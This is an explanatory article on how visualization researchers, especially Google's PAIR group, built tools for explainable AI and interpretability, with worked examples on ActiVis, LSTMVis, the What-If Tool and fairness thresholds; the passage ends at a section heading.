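# Visualization research and Google's PAIR group between explainable AI and circuits-style interpretability

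## Two aims of explanation, and the visualization researchers who worked on both

Explainable AI and circuits-style interpretability are two lines of research into why machine-learning models produce their outputs. The aim of explainable AI is to give people who use a model, build it or are affected by its decisions understandable reasons for its outputs. Researchers in circuits-style interpretability, which many of them call mechanistic interpretability, try to work out the computation inside a model from its parts and the connections between them. From about 2016, researchers with a background in data visualization (the design of charts and interactive graphics for exploring data) built tools for examining models, and several of them contributed to both lines of research. Two of them, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, announced a new Google group called People + AI Research (PAIR)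 in July 2017.

### Understanding a prediction and understanding a network

At PAIR's first conference, in September 2017, the Google vice president John Giannandrea showed a photograph that an image model had recognized as a fireboat. A picture made with integrated gradients, a method for scoring how much each pixel contributed to an output, traced the label to the boat's streams of water, according to a rough account written during the talks, Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Google AI Conference*. A harbour official who had to rely on the model could use the picture to see that the label had a sensible basis and to anticipate where the model might go wrong, for instance on a fireboat with its pumps off.

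Explainable AI serves these needs, and its success depends on the person as well as the model. A good explanation leads someone to accept the model's correct outputs and doubt its wrong ones. An explanation that only makes people more confident has failed, even if they like it.

Someone working on circuits would instead want to know which neurons respond to spray in the same photograph and which to hulls, how the network combines them into a label, and whether those neurons have other roles in other images. Elhage and colleagues gave the best-known statement of this aim in 2021, for transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. On this view, an explanation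 is good if it accurately describes the network's mechanism, whether or not a layperson could follow it.

The two aims can conflict. A reason that a nurse can use in ten seconds will leave out nearly all of the computation, and a complete account might be useless to the nurse. Mechanistic tools were still so complex that only specialists could use them, so Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built a web application for a broader audience, which they describe in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*.

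In the last year or so, circuits research has also become more practical. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now gives more of its effort to near-term safety uses, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team also turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. The people who need the answers are still mostly researchers, so circuits work remains distinct from explainable AI, but "understanding for its own sake" is a poor description of what these teams do today.

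### A network small enough to work out by hand

Both lines of research share a vocabulary, and a very small network is enough to introduce most of it. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden neuron h and one output y:

h = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

y = 0.5h

A **neuron** multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function, which here replaces any negative sum with zero. The neuron is "hidden" because it sits between the network's inputs and its output. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs are good.

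With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the sum is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so the neuron outputs 4 and the network outputs 2. The number a neuron outputs for a particular input, here 4, is its **activation**. Larger networks arrange their neurons in **layers**, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A layer of 500 neurons turns every input into a list of 500 activations, which researchers treat as a vector, or a point in 500-dimensional space.

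The **gradient** measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the other stays fixed. In the example, a small rise in x₁ raises h by twice as much, and y rises by half the increase in h, so the gradient for x₁ is 0.5 × 2 = 1. For x₂ it is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. Gradients are quick to compute even in enormous networks, which is one reason so many explanation methods start from them.

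**Attribution** estimates how much an input, or a unit inside the network, contributed to an output. A simple method multiplies each input by its gradient. Here x₁ contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and x₂ contributes 1 × (−1.5) = −1.5. These add up to 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 of the output comes from the neuron's constant.

The recipe fails easily because the gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes to the input. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the sum is −3, so the neuron and the network both output zero. Tiny changes to either input don't alter that output, so both gradients and both attributions are zero. But x₂ does matter, because lowering it from 2 to 0 raises the output to 1.5. A changed input like this, used to see what would alter the output, is called a counterfactual.

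Integrated gradients, the method behind the fireboat picture, avoids this by averaging the gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the neuron is active for the first quarter, so the average gradients are 0.25 and −0.375. Multiplying them by the inputs gives attributions of 0.25 and −0.75. Their sum, −0.5, equals the change in output from 0.5 at the blank input to 0 at the real one. The drawback is that the attributions depend on which blank input the user chooses.

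Two further methods examine or change a model's internal activations. A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from these activations. In the example, a probe could tell whether 2x₁ is greater than 3x₂ by checking whether h is above 1, and it would be right every time. In an **intervention**, the researcher changes an activation directly and observes the effect. If the researcher sets h to 0 in the first case and leaves the inputs as they were, the output falls from 2 to 0.

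Researchers can conclude from a successful probe that information is present in the activations, but they need an intervention, or something like one, to establish that the network uses it. If the output weight were zero instead of 0.5, the probe would work as well as before, but the intervention would have no effect.

An image model applies the same small detector at every position of a picture. Researchers call that detector, with its whole grid of activations, a **channel**, though they often loosely call it a neuron. A **feature** is a property of the input, such as a curve or a patch of fur, that a neuron or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of several neurons) responds to. A **circuit** is a small set of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. The toy network is a single circuit that compares two weighted inputs.

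Neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it uses the same neurons for unrelated features. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second model meant to separate these features. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one recognizable thing, even where single neurons do not.

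Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, questions whether the unpacking is necessary, arguing that the tangles in InceptionV1, the image network used in much early circuits work, came from flaws in its architecture and from weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change to the size or training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata offers the wider conclusion as a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the large companies can check whether it holds for models with unpublished designs.

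All of these methods can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### PAIR and its founders

Wattenberg and Viégas came to machine learning late. Wattenberg trained in mathematics and Viégas in design. They began working together in 2003 at IBM, where they led the lab that created Many Eyes, a public website for visualizing data. Their 2012 Wind Map uses National Weather Service data to draw the winds over the United States as moving trails. A meteorologist with 25 years in the field credited the map with a better understanding of wind patterns, according to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*.

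By 2017 Wattenberg and Viégas were both senior scientists at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group. In *PAIR* (2017), they announced the new initiative on 10 July and divided its research by audience. For engineers and researchers, PAIR would look for ways to make machine-learning systems easier to build and understand. For domain experts such as doctors, farmers and musicians, it would look for ways AI could help them in their work. For everyday users, it would focus on inclusion, meaning who benefits from the technology and who gets to shape it. The team started with 12 full-time staff, according to Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017), and two visiting professors, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT.

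The announcement also proposed thinking of AI as "a material to design with". It compared AI to computer graphics, which began as a better way of drawing pictures and ended up making new kinds of interface possible. This designer's view gives a practical reason to study a model's behaviour, since anyone who builds with a material has to know what it can do and where it fails.

On the same day, PAIR released the code for two tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive. Overview summarizes a dataset column by column, so that missing or oddly distributed values stand out. Dive lays out many individual records for an engineer to sort and group. Both show the data a model will learn from, before there is any model to explain. Wattenberg and Viégas justified this by saying that in machine learning, unlike in ordinary software, engineers have to debug the data as well as the code.

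The announcement's stated concerns were much closer to explainable AI, and it did not promise to reverse engineer a network. Still, an interest in the inside of models appeared almost at once. In the talk with the fireboat, Giannandrea also showed a view of Google's translation system in which sentences from three languages formed one cluster because they were translations of each other. This view illustrated how the network organized its inputs, but it did not explain any individual translation.

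The following year's work has the same mixture. Viégas, Holbrook and Wattenberg (2018), in *How we worked to make AI for everyone in 2018*, listed the What-If Tool, which lets people change a model's inputs without writing code, and a technique for describing a network's inner workings through human concepts, such as the stripes of a zebra. (Jess Holbrook signed that review as a third co-founder.)

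In 2020 Harvard announced that it had hired Wattenberg and Viégas as professors of computer science, to start in 2021 and 2022, and said they would step back from the daily running of PAIR. Wattenberg's remarks at the time come close to stating both aims. Wattenberg told Harvard SEAS that visualization is a technology that makes people smarter and helps them decide and communicate, and described how a deep-learning system works as "a very basic scientific problem" that is interesting in itself.

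At Harvard, Viégas and Wattenberg lead the Insight + Interaction Lab, which lists data visualization, mechanistic interpretability and artistic exploration among its approaches. Wattenberg's recent publications include work on sparse autoencoders and a survey of open problems in mechanistic interpretability (ML Anthology, *Wattenberg, Martin*). Viégas wants to use interpretability research, "usually aimed at experts", to give lay users more control, according to the Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas*. One result is a prototype that displays a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender and income during a conversation. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, traces the prototype's lineage to Wind Map.

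PAIR was part of Google Research in May 2023, when its co-leads, Dixon and Terry (2023), wrote *Responsible AI at Google Research*. By February 2026 it had moved to Google DeepMind, according to *How Google DeepMind is advancing multi-party AI research with Deliberate Lab* (Bhatia, 2026). Wattenberg remains a part-time member, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Viégas is a principal scientist at Google. Some of the group's newer work has little to do with the inside of models. Deliberate Lab, for example, is a platform for live experiments in which people and AI agents talk, negotiate or vote in groups. It had 88 experimenters and 9,195 participants in its first 12 months of public use (*Deliberate Lab*, 2025).

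The same people, then, appear in the histories of explainable AI and circuits-style interpretability, but this doesn't show what, if anything, each field took from the other through them and their tools. Circuits researchers may have drawn on methods built to explain predictions, or pictures of neurons may have changed what explanations for ordinary users could contain. The two fields may also have developed in parallel, sharing some authors but taking their main ideas from elsewhere. Shared authors are weak evidence of exchange, and a tool or concept that one field developed and the other demonstrably adopted would be much stronger evidence.

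## Visual analytics: inspecting a model through linked charts

When visualization researchers turned to neural networks, they brought a method from their own field called visual analytics, in which a person does analysis through linked interactive charts backed by computation. The method took shape in security research. According to *Walking the Path* (Wong, Rose and colleagues, 2006), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set up a centre for the subject in 2004 under the leadership of the US Department of Homeland Security. A year later, the centre led a panel that defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". In *Visual Analytics* (2008), Keim, Andrienko and colleagues defined it more specifically as combining automated analysis with interactive visualization so that people can understand very large and complex data,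 reason about it and make decisions.

The definition excludes two familiar ways of examining a model. A heatmap printed in a paper is static, so readers can't use it to examine an image other than the one its author chose. An accuracy score is computed automatically, without anyone having to inspect the results. Keim and colleagues argue that full automation works reliably only for well-defined, well-understood problems, and working out why a model keeps making certain mistakes is seldom one of them.

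A model that sorts questions by topic might get 90 percent of them right, but that score doesn't show whether the errors have anything in common. A heatmap might show which words mattered in one misclassified question. With linked charts, an engineer can select all the errors, notice that many begin with the same two words, and then look at how the model handles all the other questions that begin that way.

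### Overview, filter, detail and linked selection

Most of these interfaces owe something to a rule from Ben Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The paper repeats the line ten times in a row, once for each project that had led him to it. The overview shows the whole collection. The user then zooms in on a region of interest and filters out unwanted items. Filtering should ideally take no more than a tenth of a second, so that moving a slider feels like handling the data directly. Once a few dozen items remain, the user can click on one to see its full record.

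Shneiderman listed three further tasks: keeping a history of actions, extracting a subset for use elsewhere, and relating items to each other. Relating items matters most for neural networks. In FilmFinder, an early film browser, a user viewing a film's details could select its director, and the main display would then show only that director's films.

Coordinated views extend this to several charts at once. Each chart draws the same underlying records in a different way, so when a user selects records in one chart, the others can highlight or redraw those records. *Snap-Together Visualization* (2000) describes a system that let users build such combinations themselves by joining tables, as in a database. In its evaluation, linking an overview to a detail view improved people's performance by 30 to 80 percent, depending on the task. This shows that linking helps people use a display, but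 it doesn't show whether the display represents its subject accurately.

The rule works less well for very large datasets, because an overview of everything may be unreadable. Keim and colleagues give the example of location records from a moving vehicle or person, which form a solid tangle if an analyst plots them all. They instead use a program to extract the places where the movement stopped and group the frequent ones. The analyst then compares a map of these places with charts of the hours and weekdays of each visit to work out what each place is. They revised the rule to begin "Analyze first, Show the Important". The drawback is that the program now selects what counts as important. Keim and colleagues warn that any representation favours one interpretation of the data over the others, and they want users to be able to change the representation as well as look at it.

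### Six questions about visualizing a network

By 2018 there were enough visual analytics tools for neural networks to fill a survey. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) organized the literature by six questions. The table shows the answers alongside ActiVis, a system Kahng and others had built at Facebook.

| Question | Answers in the survey | ActiVis |
|---|---|---|
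| Why visualize? | To interpret, debug, compare or teach | To find out why a model misclassifies |
| Who is it for? | Model developers, model users, non-experts | Engineers and data scientists |
| What is shown? | Architecture, weights, single neurons, whole layers as points in space, summary numbers | Architecture and neuron activations |
| How? | Network diagrams, scatter plots, line charts, single examples, live experiments, attribution and feature visualization | A diagram, a table of activations and a scatter plot |
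| When? | During or after training | After training |
| Where? | Fields of application and research communities | Text classification and ranking at Facebook |

The three groups differ in how much they know. Model developers build networks for a living. Model users have some technical background but are new to neural networks, and may download a finished network and adapt it. Non-experts range from students to anyone with an AI-powered device. Much of the work for non-experts is educational and uses small networks that people can train in a web browser, so the survey offers little to someone like the harbour official, who needs a reason for one output.

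Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between user groups are loose. They describe both ActiVis and LSTMVis under model users. LSTMVis is a Harvard tool for text models, and its designers aimed first at "architects", people who develop new kinds of network and know the internals well.

In their survey, Hohman and colleagues call it reductionist to think of a network as layers of neurons joined by weights, but they still treat the neurons as "a source of data to investigate." An analyst can look at activations by neuron, by position in an image, or by channel. The survey also covers feature visualization, in which an optimization program generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Hohman and colleagues attribute this technique to AI and computer-vision researchers, note that its results are rarely interactive, and relay a doubt about whether a neuron has a consistent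 meaning across inputs.

The survey is good evidence that in 2018 visualization researchers were reading the work on pictures of neurons and proposing to build it into their interfaces. It contains no evidence that the people making the pictures had borrowed anything from visual analytics in return.

### ActiVis: comparing single examples with groups

Work on ActiVis began in April 2016. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes design sessions with more than 15 Facebook engineers, researchers and data scientists, who examined models in two ways. Some kept their own test cases, such as the sentence "Let's take a cab", which a model for detecting transport requests should recognize. Others, whose data had thousands of numerical measurements, learned little from single cases and preferred to compare groups, such as articles on different topics. Existing tools for neural networks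 did not support both approaches together.

The program shows activations in a table. Each column is a neuron in one layer, and each row is either a single input or a group of inputs that the user has defined. A darker circle means a stronger activation. A group's circle shows the average, so if three questions activate a neuron at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the circle has the shade for 0.6. Because groups and single inputs are rows of the same table, an engineer can put a puzzling input directly beneath the class it should belong to.

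Three other views surround the table. A diagram of the model's operations lets the user choose a layer. A scatter plot places inputs with similar activations near each other, and a panel of small squares separates correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones. Hovering over a row for a group highlights the group's members in the scatter plot, and clicking a dot or square adds that input to the table.

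Kahng and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented user, Susan, whose model sorts questions into six categories. The questions come from a real public collection of 5,500. Susan opens the last hidden layer and sees a distinct pattern of activations for each category, which looks promising. But the categories overlap in the scatter plot. The panel of squares shows many errors among the questions that ask for a number, and the colours of their borders show that the model often misclassified them as requests for a description. Susan adds two correctly classified questions and two errors to the table, and their activation patterns differ sharply.

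Susan reads the misclassified questions and finds that many begin with "What is". Requests for a description often begin this way, but "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" asks for a number. Susan therefore defines a group of all the questions with this opening. The group's row shows no clear pattern, and Susan concludes that the model may not have learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question. The next step is to train new models that use longer runs of words.

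The group's row doesn't fully support Susan's conclusion about it. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for every question about a number and 0 for every request for a description. Its average over a group with equal numbers of both would be 0.5, the same as if it output 0.5 for everything. So a mixed group's row can look murky even when the model separates the two kinds perfectly. The individual errors are better evidence here, and Susan would learn more by splitting the group by true category and comparing the two halves.

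During the design, one researcher wanted more detail than averages, so Kahng and colleagues tried showing the spread of each neuron's activations. Other researchers warned that these summaries could also mislead, since they might miss patterns that involve many neurons together. The team responded with the scatter plot.

ActiVis showed neuron activations to working engineers two years before Summit added a map of the connections between neurons. Its diagram shows how operations connect, such as a convolution feeding into the next step, but not which neurons influence which, so it does not reveal circuits. An engineer can discover that a neuron responds to questions about places without learning how the network computes that response.

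### LSTMVis: searching for a pattern of hidden units

In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) studied a different kind of network, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, which it updates using each new word and the previous list. An LSTM language model predicts the next word from the current list. Each number is the activation of one hidden unit. Strobelt and colleagues wanted to find out what information these units carry as the network reads.

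Earlier researchers had usually drawn the units as a heatmap with one row per unit. Strobelt and colleagues tried that and gave it up, because colour shows exact values poorly and because neighbouring rows look related even though their order means nothing. LSTMVis draws each unit's activation as a line along the sentence. Several hundred lines are too many to read, so the user drags across a phrase and sets a threshold, and the program keeps only the units whose activation stays at or above the threshold for the whole phrase.

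A small example with invented numbers shows the procedure. The network has five hidden units, and the sentence is "She painted the old harbour again".

| Unit | painted | the | old | harbour | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

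The user selects "the old harbour" with a threshold of 0.5. Units 1, 2 and 4 stay above the threshold for all three words, so the selected set is S₁ = {1, 2, 4}. Unit 3 has the highest activation of any unit on "old", but it is not in the set because its activation is too low on "the" and "harbour".

The user can also require that a unit be off just before or just after the phrase. Unit 2 is already at 0.6 on "painted", so requiring units to be off before the phrase removes it and leaves units 1 and 4. Raising the threshold to 0.65 instead would leave only unit 2, so the units the user goes on to interpret depend on these settings.

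Next the program searches the rest of the text. For each candidate passage it finds the set S₂ of units that are on throughout, and it ranks the passages by how many units S₂ shares with S₁. If two passages tie, the one with fewer extra units comes first, and the program breaks any remaining ties by length. Suppose the search with S₁ = {1, 2, 4} covers these three passages:

- "a very long letter", from "He wrote a very long letter", with units {1, 2, 4} on: three shared, none extra.
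- "his sister", from "They met his sister", with units {1, 2, 4, 5} on: three shared, one extra.
- "has quickly sold", from "The firm has quickly sold", with units {2, 5} on: one shared, one extra.

The program lists them in that order. The two best matches are noun phrases like the original, which suggests that units 1, 2 and 4 together mark a noun phrase. But in all three sentences the noun phrase also follows a verb, so the units might mark the object of a verb instead. To test this, the user could select a noun phrase at the start of a sentence and see whether the same units come on.

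With a positive threshold, the rule also misses any unit that signals the phrase by staying strongly negative, because it counts a unit as on only when its activation is high.

On real data, Strobelt and colleagues used a language model with two layers and 650 hidden units, trained on newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, with various lengths and opening words. When they selected a stretch that began "has invited", the matches were verb phrases. The model had been trained only to predict the next word, not to label phrases.

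Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis and can only supply clues, so they checked it outside the tool. They computed the set of active units for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated part of the text and projected these sets onto a plane, where the two kinds of phrase fell into separate regions. This is much stronger evidence than a few good matches because it covers the whole annotated sample rather than hand-picked examples. It shows that the units contain information distinguishing noun phrases from verb phrases. Like the successful probe on the toy network whose output weight was zero, it leaves open whether the model uses that information to choose the next word.

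In text, single units were seldom interpretable, except for some that responded to quotation marks, brackets or commas. But in a model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, one unit could switch on at the start of a familiar chord progression and stay on until it resolved. The text results fit the later view that it is often more useful to interpret combinations of neurons than single ones. Researchers have since built visual-analytics tools for the features of sparse autoencoders.

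LSTMVis also departs from Shneiderman's rule. Strobelt and colleagues tried starting with an overview of all the hidden states, but it revealed few interpretable patterns in large datasets, so they had the user begin with a phrase and a hunch instead. That makes the search manageable, but the user is unlikely to find a pattern that no one thought to look for.

### Does a useful tool show what the model does?

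Three Facebook employees evaluated ActiVis, each in a 60-minute session. They answered questions about their work, were introduced to the system, and then explored a model of their own while thinking aloud. Kahng and colleagues planned a longer study of how the system affects model training but had not yet carried it out. For LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues reported case studies and figures on public interest. The project drew about 5,600 visitors in the first week, and after 300 days other programmers had made over 95 copies of the code. Only about 10 percent of visitors tried the online demonstration, and most of those kept to the datasets from the introductory video.

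This was normal for the field. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on visualization tools for machine learning, including both of these. All 52 used a case study in which an expert, or an imagined user, reaches an insight with the tool, but only eight measured how well people performed with it. Nineteen described what happened to the model or its training after someone acted on an insight. Subramonyam and Hullman had chosen papers that explained how their tools could lead to changes in a model, so it was reasonable to look for evidence of those changes.

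They also found that the same few experts often advised on a design and then judged the result. Many papers used famous datasets and counted it as a success when the tool revealed a pattern researchers already knew. In most cases, the authors took an expert's observation as sound because an expert had made it.

An expert can find a tool useful and still be wrong about the model. "Carol", a data scientist in the ActiVis study, noticed that some neurons did not activate at all and guessed that different training settings would improve the model. Computing each neuron's highest activation over the full dataset would show whether those neurons are idle. Her guess about the settings is a causal claim, and Kahng and colleagues report only that she decided to change them. Even a better score would not prove her diagnosis, because new settings change much else in the network besides the idle neurons.

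Usefulness and accuracy therefore need different experiments, and LSTMVis might pass one and fail the other. A researcher could test whether the model relies on the noun-phrase units by setting them to zero in the middle of a phrase and checking whether this changes the predicted next word more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units does. The researcher could test whether the tool helps by giving faulty models to two groups of engineers, only one of which has the tool, and counting the faults each group finds.

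The visualization community replies that many of these projects are design studies, in which researchers analyse a particular problem with the people who have it, build a system for it, and reflect on what they learned. A case study then shows that the tool can lead to an insight at least once, but not how well it works for the average user. Exploration also helps researchers come up with hypotheses, which they need before they can run a controlled test. Without the matches on their screen, Strobelt and colleagues would have had little reason to compare the hidden units across thousands of phrases.

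Subramonyam and Hullman accept most of this defence and say it may be too early to expect results that replicate and generalize. They object when authors generalize from a few cases to the claim that human insight improves models, or cite earlier case studies as proof that visual analytics has had "great success" with neural networks. The defence holds for LSTMVis, whose designers called their findings clues and followed one up with a separate analysis. It is weaker for ActiVis. The most complete success story there describes a ranking model that improves after an engineer notices idle neurons, but Kahng and colleagues composed that scenario from conversations with staff.

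Among other remedies, Subramonyam and Hullman ask authors to report how a model performed before and after each change, where users made mistakes or got confused, and how long it took to find the examples in the paper. The search time matters because a tool that yields an insight in an hour is far more useful to an engineer than one that takes weeks, but a published case study can make the two look alike. They credit Strobelt and colleagues with at least disclosing that they had explored many analyses before choosing which to present.

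## Testing a model from outside: the What-If Tool and the Language Interpretability Tool

ActiVis and LSTMVis both display what happens inside a network. Two later PAIR tools, the What-If Tool and the Language Interpretability Tool, start with a simpler method in which the user changes an input, runs the model again and compares the outputs. If a user lowers x₂ in the toy network and the output rises, they learn that x₂ matters for that input without needing to know that the network has a hidden neuron. This is probing from outside, or treating the model as a black box, and is unrelated to the small trained classifiers also called probes. It shows how outputs depend on inputs but not the mechanism that connects them.

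Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018, and Wexler (2018) introduced it in *The What-If Tool* as a way to examine a model without writing code. A longer paper co-written by Wattenberg and Viégas, *The What-If Tool: Interactive Probing of Machine Learning Models*, followed at IEEE VIS, the main academic conference on data visualization. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) explain in that paper why the tool does not show a model's internals. Users often cannot access them, and a tool that needs only inputs and outputs works with almost any model. Participants in the usability studies also disliked writing the model-specific code that a view of the internals would have required.

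The team had hoped to reach data journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users must bring a trained model and a dataset, so the audience narrowed to people with some machine-learning experience, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers.

### Editing one record

Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data* applies the What-If Tool to a simple linear model that predicts, from 1994 US census records, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and the tool initially treats 0.5 or more as a prediction of high income. One 42-year-old has a score of 0.472. When the user changes the age to 48 and reruns the model, the score rises to 0.510 and the prediction changes to high income. The score rose by only 0.038, but the prediction changed because this person was already close to the threshold.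 The change in score therefore shows the effect of an edit better than the change in prediction does.

A partial dependence plot automates such edits. The tool takes one record, tries ten evenly spaced values of a numeric feature (or the most common values of a categorical one), and plots the score for each. A global version averages the scores over all loaded records. Like the group rows in ActiVis, this average can hide opposite effects that cancel out.

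Wexler and colleagues give an example where a single edit would have misled the user. Their neural network gave a score of 0.336 to a person with capital gains of $3,411. Raising the gains to $20,000 lifted the score to 0.991, which might suggest that larger gains always raise the score. But the partial dependence plot dips because the network treats small gains as a sign of lower income than no gains. Ninety percent of the people in the data had no capital gains, which Wexler and colleagues think helps explain why the network learned essentially to ignore zeros.

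### The most similar person with a different result

Users also ask what would have to be different for the model to approve a particular loan. The tool then searches the dataset for the **nearest counterfactual**, which is the record most similar to the chosen one but with a different prediction. Unlike an edited record, it always comes from the data.

The search compares two records one feature at a time. For a numeric feature, the distance is the absolute difference between the two values divided by the feature's standard deviation across the dataset, which puts dollars and years on a common scale. For a categorical feature, the distance is zero if the values match; otherwise, it is the probability that two records drawn at random would share a value for that feature. By default, the tool adds up these distances (the L¹ norm). The user can instead choose the square root of the sum of their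 squares (the L² norm), which gives more weight to one large difference than to several small ones.

Suppose a model rejects a 30-year-old applicant who earns $40,000 and rents a home. In this invented dataset, the standard deviation is $20,000 for income and 10 years for age. Sixty percent of applicants rent and 40 percent own, so two random applicants match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The model approved three other people:

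| Applicant | Income | Age | Housing | Distance on each feature | L¹ | L² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $54,000 | 30 | Rents | 0.70, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ben | $44,000 | 32 | Owns | 0.20, 0.20, 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Carla | $40,000 | 45 | Rents | 0, 1.50, 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With the default setting, Ana is nearest, and the only visible difference is $14,000 of income. With L², Ben is nearest, although he owns a home and is slightly older and better paid. The model is the same in both cases. The answer can also change with the dataset, since a few very rich applicants would increase the standard deviation of income and bring Ana even closer. Users who run the tool in a programming notebook can supply their own measure, according to Google PAIR's *What-If Tool*.

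Under the rule for categories, a mismatch adds almost 1 to the distance when nearly everyone in the data has the same value, but almost nothing when the feature has hundreds of evenly spread values.

### Groups and thresholds

The tool can also split the data by one feature, or by two at once, such as sex and race, and show the accuracy and errors for each group. In the census walkthrough, the model is more accurate for women than for men, but it predicts a high income for 28 percent of men and only 10 percent of women. A lender who based loan decisions on these predictions would approve men nearly three times as often as women.

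One response is to give each group its own threshold. Wattenberg and Viégas had already explored this with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive simulation of a lender. The reader can drag the thresholds for a blue and an orange group and watch the lender's profit change. Wexler and colleagues wanted to extend this kind of exploration to real models.

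The right thresholds depend on what the user counts as fair. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compare two criteria that the tool later offered. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approved application, Y = 1 for someone who would repay, and A for the person's group:

Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

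The lender satisfies demographic parity by approving the same share of each group, and equal opportunity by approving the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

An invented example with ten applicants in each group shows that the two can conflict. These are their credit scores:

- Blue: 95, 90, 80, 70, 55 and 45 would repay; 65, 40, 30 and 20 would default.
- Orange: 75, 55 and 50 would repay; 65, 45, 35, 30, 25, 20 and 10 would default.

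The lender approves blue applicants who score 60 or more. Five of the ten qualify, including four of the six who would repay. The lender must now choose a threshold for the orange group.

| Rule | Orange threshold | Blue approved | Orange approved | Blue repayers approved | Orange repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 60 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Equal opportunity | 55 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
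| Demographic parity | 45 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve two of the three orange repayers, which leaves the orange group with fewer loans than the blue group. Demographic parity requires five orange approvals, which include every orange repayer, so blue repayers are less likely to be approved than orange ones. With the blue threshold at 60, no orange threshold satisfies both criteria. A threshold of 60 for both groups satisfies neither, but it gives the right decision for seven of the ten people in each group, so it meets another of the tool's criteria, equal accuracy.

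These definitions are easy to confuse. Wexler and colleagues summarize equal opportunity as similar percentages of correct predictions among the people predicted positive, but that is a different measure. In the equal-opportunity row above, this percentage differs between the groups, since four of the five approved blue applicants would repay but only two of the three approved orange applicants would.

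Hardt and colleagues argue against demographic parity for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same share of each. And when repayment rates differ between the groups, the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor, which here would approve six blue applicants and three orange ones. These are good objections if the repayment records fairly measure who deserves a loan, but past discrimination can affect the records too. Weinberger's *Playing with AI Fairness* gives the example of women whose work histories look weaker because of maternity leave. Equal opportunity uses the recorded outcomes as its standard, so it doesn't protect against errors in them.

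For the census model, the tool achieves demographic parity with a threshold of 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women, so that 16 percent of each group get loans. The model then misses many more high earners among the men and produces many more false positives among the women. The thresholds also depend on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, which the user has to set. With a single threshold for everyone, the tool recommends 0.4 if the two are equally bad and 0.77 if a false positive is twice as bad. The tool can calculate these trade-offs, but Weinberger argues that only people can decide which kind of fairness they want.

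Wexler and colleagues at first linked the threshold sliders to the main display, so moving a slider rearranged the dots for individual people. Visual analytics researchers recommend this kind of linked interaction, but users found the constant movement confusing and slow. The team replaced the dots with a table of correct and incorrect predictions and a curve showing the error trade-off.

### Two bugs and a police dataset

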